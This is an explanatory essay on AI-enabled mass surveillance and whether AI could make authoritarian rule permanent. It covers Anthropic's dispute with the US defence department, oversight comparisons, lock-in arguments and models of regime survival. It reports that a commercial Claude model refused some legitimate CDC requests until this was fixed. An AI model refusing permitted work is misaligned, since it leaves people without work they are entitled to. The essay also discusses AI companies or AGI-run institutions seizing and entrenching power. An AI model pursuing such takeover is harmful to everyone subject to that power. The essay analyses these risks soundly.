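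On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and warned that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

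These cases concern the blacklisting, so they will not settle whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale. They do show that the disputed limit was weak. Lin's order describes it as purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. The department's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

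A refusal trained into the model would be harder to ignore. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Commanders have good reason to fear a model that stops working in the middle of an operation, but a model that never refuses removes one possible check on unlawful orders.

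### Who can say no

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. "The operator" means the agency that runs the searches.

| System | Who authorises a search | Who can see the log | Who can sue | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow metro | The operator | Perhaps nobody | Those detained, but most appeals fail | The government |
| Live search under the EU AI Act | A judge or independent authority | Regulators receive notice of each use | People affected, in national courts | Courts, regulators or the national parliament |
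| British police vans | A senior police officer | The operator, which publishes overall results | Anyone probably scanned | Police chiefs, courts or Parliament |
| US immigration app | The officer with the phone | The operator | People scanned, and states | The government, courts or Congress |
| Claude at the defence department | The operator | The operator, not Anthropic | A person watched, if they find out | The government, courts or Congress |

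In the table, only the EU's rules for live searches usually require someone outside the operator to approve a search in advance. Elsewhere, outsiders mostly become involved after someone has lost an evening or a job, or spent a few months in detention. A lawsuit can still change how the next person is treated, as Bridges's did, but only where the government obeys the court.

A later government can turn many of these systems to new purposes without replacing the cameras. Moscow's authorities repurposed theirs without a change of government, targeting football fans first, then protesters and then conscripts. Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a country has connected facial recognition to its national identity database, removing it is difficult whoever is in power. A new government may also find reasons to keep what it inherits, since the same cameras help police catch thieves.

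Limits on the data a government holds are harder to undo than rules on oversight. A parliament can repeal a rule that requires a judge's approval, and a minister can appoint a more obliging regulator, but neither can search records that an earlier government deleted or never collected. London's police say they immediately delete the face templates of passers-by who do not match their watchlist, whereas a photograph that a US immigration officer takes in 2026 could remain on file until 2041, after four more presidential elections.

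A determined government may get its cameras anyway, and ready-made systems have made this quicker, but installing a network still takes time and money and gives journalists, judges and voters a chance to notice. Changing a watchlist takes only minutes. If a future British government made it a crime to organise certain strikes, the police could add this year's organisers to the watchlist the next morning, though they could not use the vans' deleted templates to find out who had walked to last year's meetings.

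## Whether AI-backed control could become permanent

Better surveillance could plausibly keep an authoritarian regime in power for decades longer. Permanence is a much stronger claim, because the regime's yearly chance of falling would have to stay close to zero through every succession, recession and war. Writers who think permanent control is possible mostly base their arguments on future AI that could do the work of officials, soldiers and even rulers, rather than on cameras and message filters.

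### The argument for lock-in

Lock-in means a society has reached a state it is very unlikely ever to leave. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) applies the idea to humanity as a whole, describing an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He counts this as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that such a trap might sound technologically impossible for now, but that current trends would not have to change much to produce it.

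The economist Bryan Caplan wrote an early version of the argument, "The Totalitarian Threat", for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that tries to control nearly every part of life. In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main ones did not last long. Military defeat ended Hitler's regime after less than 13 years, killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. The Communist Party still governs China, so a regime can outlive its totalitarian phase.

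Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. He argues that the answer depends on succession, because the next leader may not share the last one's convictions. Rival countries make this problem worse. A regime that shuts out foreign ideas falls behind its rivals, but if it lets them in, its future leaders may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore thinks the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the succession problem, and the most dangerous political change is a move towards world government, which would have no rivals.

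*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could store its goals as digital data and pursue them for millions of years. AGI is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Computers already protect data by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose a machine keeps three copies and repairs them annually. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are corrupted by the end of the year is only about 3 in a million. This guards against random errors, but not against someone who can rewrite all three copies. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that such lock-in is feasible, which does not mean that it is likely.

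Surveillance matters more in Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. His concern is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a population of AI systems more capable than human experts. Like Forethought, Amodei argues that AI could let rulers stop depending on people who might refuse orders. He writes that it could also read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Armed drones could follow citizens around, and AI companions that had known their users for years could change their users' beliefs.

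Amodei uses the argument to oppose selling chips to China, and he has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he runs a company that competes with Chinese AI developers. But he also lists AI companies among those who might seize power this way.

Together, these texts support an argument with five premises:

1. The regime can find its opponents before they organise.
2. It can enforce its orders without relying on people who might refuse.
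3. It can pass power to new leaders, or to machines, without its aims changing.
4. No foreign rival can defeat it or win over its elite.
5. It can keep its economy and equipment working, and recover from disasters.

Facial recognition, police data platforms and censorship mainly help a regime find its opponents, and they contribute much less to the argument's other premises. The five premises are related, because an AI system capable of replacing soldiers could probably also run factories and advise on foreign policy. This makes the argument more plausible for a future regime with very advanced AI than it would be if the premises were unrelated. In that case, if each had a 50% chance of being true, all five would hold only about 3% of the time.

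The few published estimates are informed guesses. On Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower. Holden Karnofsky thinks this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

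### From a longer life to a permanent one

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and it will last 1/*h* years on average.

| Yearly chance of falling | Expected life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 22% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | about 1 in 23,000 |
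| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.5% | 90% |

A government that cut its yearly risk of falling from 3% to 1% would nearly triple its chance of surviving for half a century. Many people would spend their whole adult lives under it, but it would still almost certainly fall within a thousand years. An even chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk of about 0.07%, and an even chance of lasting a million years would require about 1 in 1.4 million.

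The same formula can convert Caplan's 5% estimate into a yearly risk. If a world totalitarian government has a 50% chance of emerging, it must then have a 10% chance of lasting a thousand years to match his estimate. That implies a yearly risk of ending of about 0.23%. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, the yearly risk for monarchies since 1946 was about 2%, nearly nine times as high.

Nobody knows *h* for a kind of regime that has never existed. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that an AI-backed regime would face a 1% risk of falling each year, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the yearly risk would be only 0.001%. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.001%. Evidence from past dictatorships therefore cannot rule out lock-in. But anyone who predicts lock-in needs a reason to believe the very low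 figure, since no regime type in the post-war data had a yearly risk close to it.

Authoritarian rule can also outlast any one regime. If a country's authoritarian regimes each have a 3% chance of falling in any year, and half of those that fall are replaced by another autocracy, the country's yearly chance of becoming democratic is only 1.5%. After 50 years, there is a 22% chance that the original regime is still in power, but a 47% chance that the country has not been a democracy at any point in that time. A new ruler could take over the old one's cameras and databases on the first day, so surveillance might help keep a country authoritarian even if it did little to protect any particular government.

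### How authoritarian rule ends

Svolik's count of leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means gives a rough idea of how much of the danger surveillance could remove.

| How rule ends | Leaders, 1946–2008 | What today's tools could do |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 (68%) | Expose plotters, if the ruler controls the system |
| Popular uprising | 32 (11%) | Find organisers early and identify crowds later |
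| Resignation under pressure to democratise | 30 (10%) | Weaken the pressure |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | Find some of the plotters |
| Foreign intervention | 16 (5%) | Very little |
| Lost election | Not counted | Hide scandals and track the opposition |
| Failed succession | Not counted | Little, if the heirs disagree |
| Reform from the top | Not counted | Little, because the reformers control the tools |

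Suppose a regime has a 3% risk of ending each year, divided among causes in the same proportions as for the leaders Svolik studied. If surveillance prevented every uprising and removed all public pressure to democratise, the risk would fall to 2.4%, and the regime's expected life would rise from 33 years to 42. If it also prevented every coup and assassination, leaving foreign intervention as the only danger, the risk would fall to 0.16%. The regime could then expect to last about 630 years, with a one in five chance of reaching 1,000. Caplan worries so much about a world government partly because no foreign power could invade it.

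The calculation is only an illustration, because Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes. His data also end in 2008, before the Arab Spring, so they may understate the danger rulers now face from the public. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, argues that protest has become a more common way for autocrats to fall, while coups account for a smaller share. They attribute this partly to a change in Western powers' priorities after the Cold War. If protest now makes up 40% of the danger instead of 20%, tools that stop people from organising are worth twice as much to a ruler.

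Even a ruler who has nothing to fear from his colleagues eventually leaves office. Svolik points out that a foreign occupier brought down Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and a stroke killed Stalin. Surveillance could have warned Gaddafi of the uprising sooner, but it would have been little use against an invading army or a stroke.

AI surveillance could concentrate power in a dictator while making his regime less likely to outlast him. Svolik argues that committees with regular meetings and formal rules, such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, let a dictator's allies see whether he is taking more power than they agreed to. These committees help authoritarian regimes survive their leaders, and AI surveillance could undermine them. If the leader alone can read everyone's messages, he can watch his colleagues while they learn less about him. This might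 help him become an established autocrat, but such regimes often fall with their leaders.

A leader's expectations about life after power may affect whether he agrees to reform. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of leaders who ruled personally were exiled, imprisoned or died violently after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in regimes dominated by a party. When party-dominated regimes collapsed, 80% of their leaders avoided all three fates if the country became democratic, but only 36% did if another autocracy took over. A dictator who has used surveillance to jail thousands of people may have more reason to fear losing office, and therefore to keep using surveillance.

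A regime's risk of losing power also varies from year to year. *Autocratic Elections* argues that elections threaten authoritarian regimes just before and after the vote, but may strengthen them in the long run by helping them repress opponents and win people over. In 1982 Mexico's ruling party won the presidency with 74.4% of the vote, and it stayed in power until 2000. If a regime faces a 10% risk in election years and 1% in other years, it can gain a lot from a tool that works for a few weeks. Moscow's police used facial recognition in much this way, detaining known activists on a handful of important dates.

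### Whether regimes with these tools last longer

The best-known cross-country comparison is *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. The essay reported that dictatorships that survived between 2000 and 2017 had used more digital repression, on average, than those that collapsed. Digital repression includes online censorship, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring as well as AI, so the finding is not specifically about facial recognition or police data platforms.

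Stronger regimes may buy more surveillance technology. In a hypothetical group of 100 regimes, half are rich and have a 1% risk of falling each year, and half are poor and have a 4% risk. Four-fifths of the rich regimes buy surveillance systems, but only a fifth of the poor ones do, and the systems have no effect on the risk of falling. The buyers have an average risk of 1.6%, compared with 3.4% for the others. Buyers are less than half as likely to fall, but only because most of them were already rich.

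Timing can create the same false impression. A regime that fell in 2003 never had the chance to buy the technology of 2015, so comparing surviving regimes with fallen ones may make the technology look more protective than it is. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing regimes in the same year, before they know which will fall. Bias could also make the technology look less protective than it is. Beraja and colleagues found that less democratic countries bought more Chinese surveillance AI when they had more unrest, so the buyers may include governments that were already unstable.

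Studies within China avoid some of these problems, but they measure protest rather than the regime's survival. The same party has governed every Chinese city throughout, so comparing cities can't show whether facial recognition keeps it in power.

There are also few regime collapses to study. Suppose 90 autocracies each face a 3% yearly risk of collapse, and half of them have systems that cut it to 2%. Over ten years, on average, about eight of the 45 regimes with the systems would collapse, compared with about 12 of the 45 without them. A gap of four could easily arise by chance, even in an ideal experiment. So researchers may need decades to detect an effect that would matter a great deal to people living under these regimes, and the technology will have changed by then.

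### Money, rivals and heirs

Economic decline can weaken a regime even when it knows exactly who its opponents are. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of a book on dictatorships by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, attributes the Soviet collapse to economic decay, leaders' misjudgement of reform and the loss of international support. The Soviet Union had a huge secret police force, but the police could not end shortages by reporting them. A government with widespread camera surveillance may face the same difficulty when it can no longer pay pensions or maintain the cameras.

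More advanced AI might weaken this objection. Amodei suggests it could make economies grow 10% to 20% a year. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. A ruler who owned most of the machines would need fewer workers and taxpayers, so he could more safely ignore them. But he would still need chips, electricity and replacement parts, and he would depend on foreign suppliers for any of these his country imported.

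Caplan and Amodei disagree about whether rival states would prevent permanent tyranny. Caplan thinks rivals would make it harder, because a closed country falls behind. Amodei writes that the world could split into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each would use AI to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. If AI did most of the scientific research, a regime could perhaps keep up with its rivals without sending its future leaders abroad to study, which would remove much of the dilemma Caplan describes. But a rival with better AI could still defeat the regime or give its dissidents better tools.

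A world government would face none of this pressure. One reader of Caplan's extracts on Econlib commented that its citizens would have no other country to compare it with. Another reader, responding to the general worry about world government, argued that a would-be despot would also lack a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers. But rulers can find enemies at home too, as the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang shows, so the absence of foreign threats would be weak protection.

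Opponents can use AI as well. A worker organising a strike could use it to translate leaflets, find a safer way to send messages or work out which cameras she will pass. Amodei argues that countermeasures will succeed only if the people using them have AI about as powerful as the state's. That is probably true of a battle between drone armies, but opponents do not always need such powerful AI. For example, an engineer could warn everyone on a watchlist by leaking it. Foreign governments can also help, and Amodei wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. Opponents would lose this support if every powerful country became authoritarian.

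Succession may be the hardest problem for a human dynasty. A founder can choose a loyal successor but not the rulers who follow, and people's aims change over generations even if nobody rebels. Longer lives would only delay the problem, since a leader who never aged could still die in an accident or change his mind. Only AI systems that kept the same goals indefinitely would solve it, and the ruler would have to trust them completely, because if their goals differed slightly from his, he might make permanent something he never wanted.

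### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that worldwide surveillance might be needed to save civilisation. According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he reasons that if technology keeps advancing without new safeguards, people who want to cause a catastrophe will eventually have the means to do so. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, which criticises the idea, quotes him as writing that a general ability to deal with such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

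Huemer (2020) starts from a similar argument. New technologies tend to be more powerful and cheaper than old ones, and people can misuse almost all of them. If this continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

The case depends heavily on how many people would want to. Suppose a million people have the ability to release a deadly engineered virus, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of trying in any given year. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is

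1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

and an attempt within 50 years is almost certain. Surveillance that stopped 99% of attempts would cut the 50-year risk to about 5%. But if the surveillance system also created a 0.2% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, that would add up to about 9.5% over the same period. In this example the system is still clearly worth having, if the two outcomes are equally bad.

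The conclusion reverses if destructive people are rarer. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If each person's yearly chance of trying were 1 in 10 billion, the 50-year risk without surveillance would be only 0.5%, and surveillance would be far more dangerous than the threat it is meant to prevent. Amodei takes the threat seriously because AI could give a trained virologist's skills to a disturbed person who lacks the patience to acquire them. He says that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. He concedes that such people may not choose a biological attack, but thinks relying on that would be reckless.

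Caplan warns that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could bring about a worse one. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that mass surveillance could do more harm than good and that other defences exist. Its writer adds in the comments that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a dangerous biological technology. A commenter replies that Bostrom would agree, since he analyses surveillance as one option, not as a cure for every risk. Bostrom's argument is strongest for a threat that no such defence can stop, and nobody can know in advance whether such a threat will appear.

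An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues for early warning and backup systems over "omniscient surveillance". It argues that democracies adapt better to unexpected threats, citing the mRNA vaccines that private companies developed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Vaccines that arrive months later would help less against a virus designed to kill quickly, although monitoring for new diseases could give doctors a head start.

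Governments can also monitor dangerous materials instead of everyone who might misuse them. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports legally requiring such companies to screen their orders, along with filters that stop AI models from helping to make biological weapons. Neither measure would stop every attacker, and someone who could make DNA at home would avoid the companies. But a government can inspect a few dozen companies without tracking the whole population.
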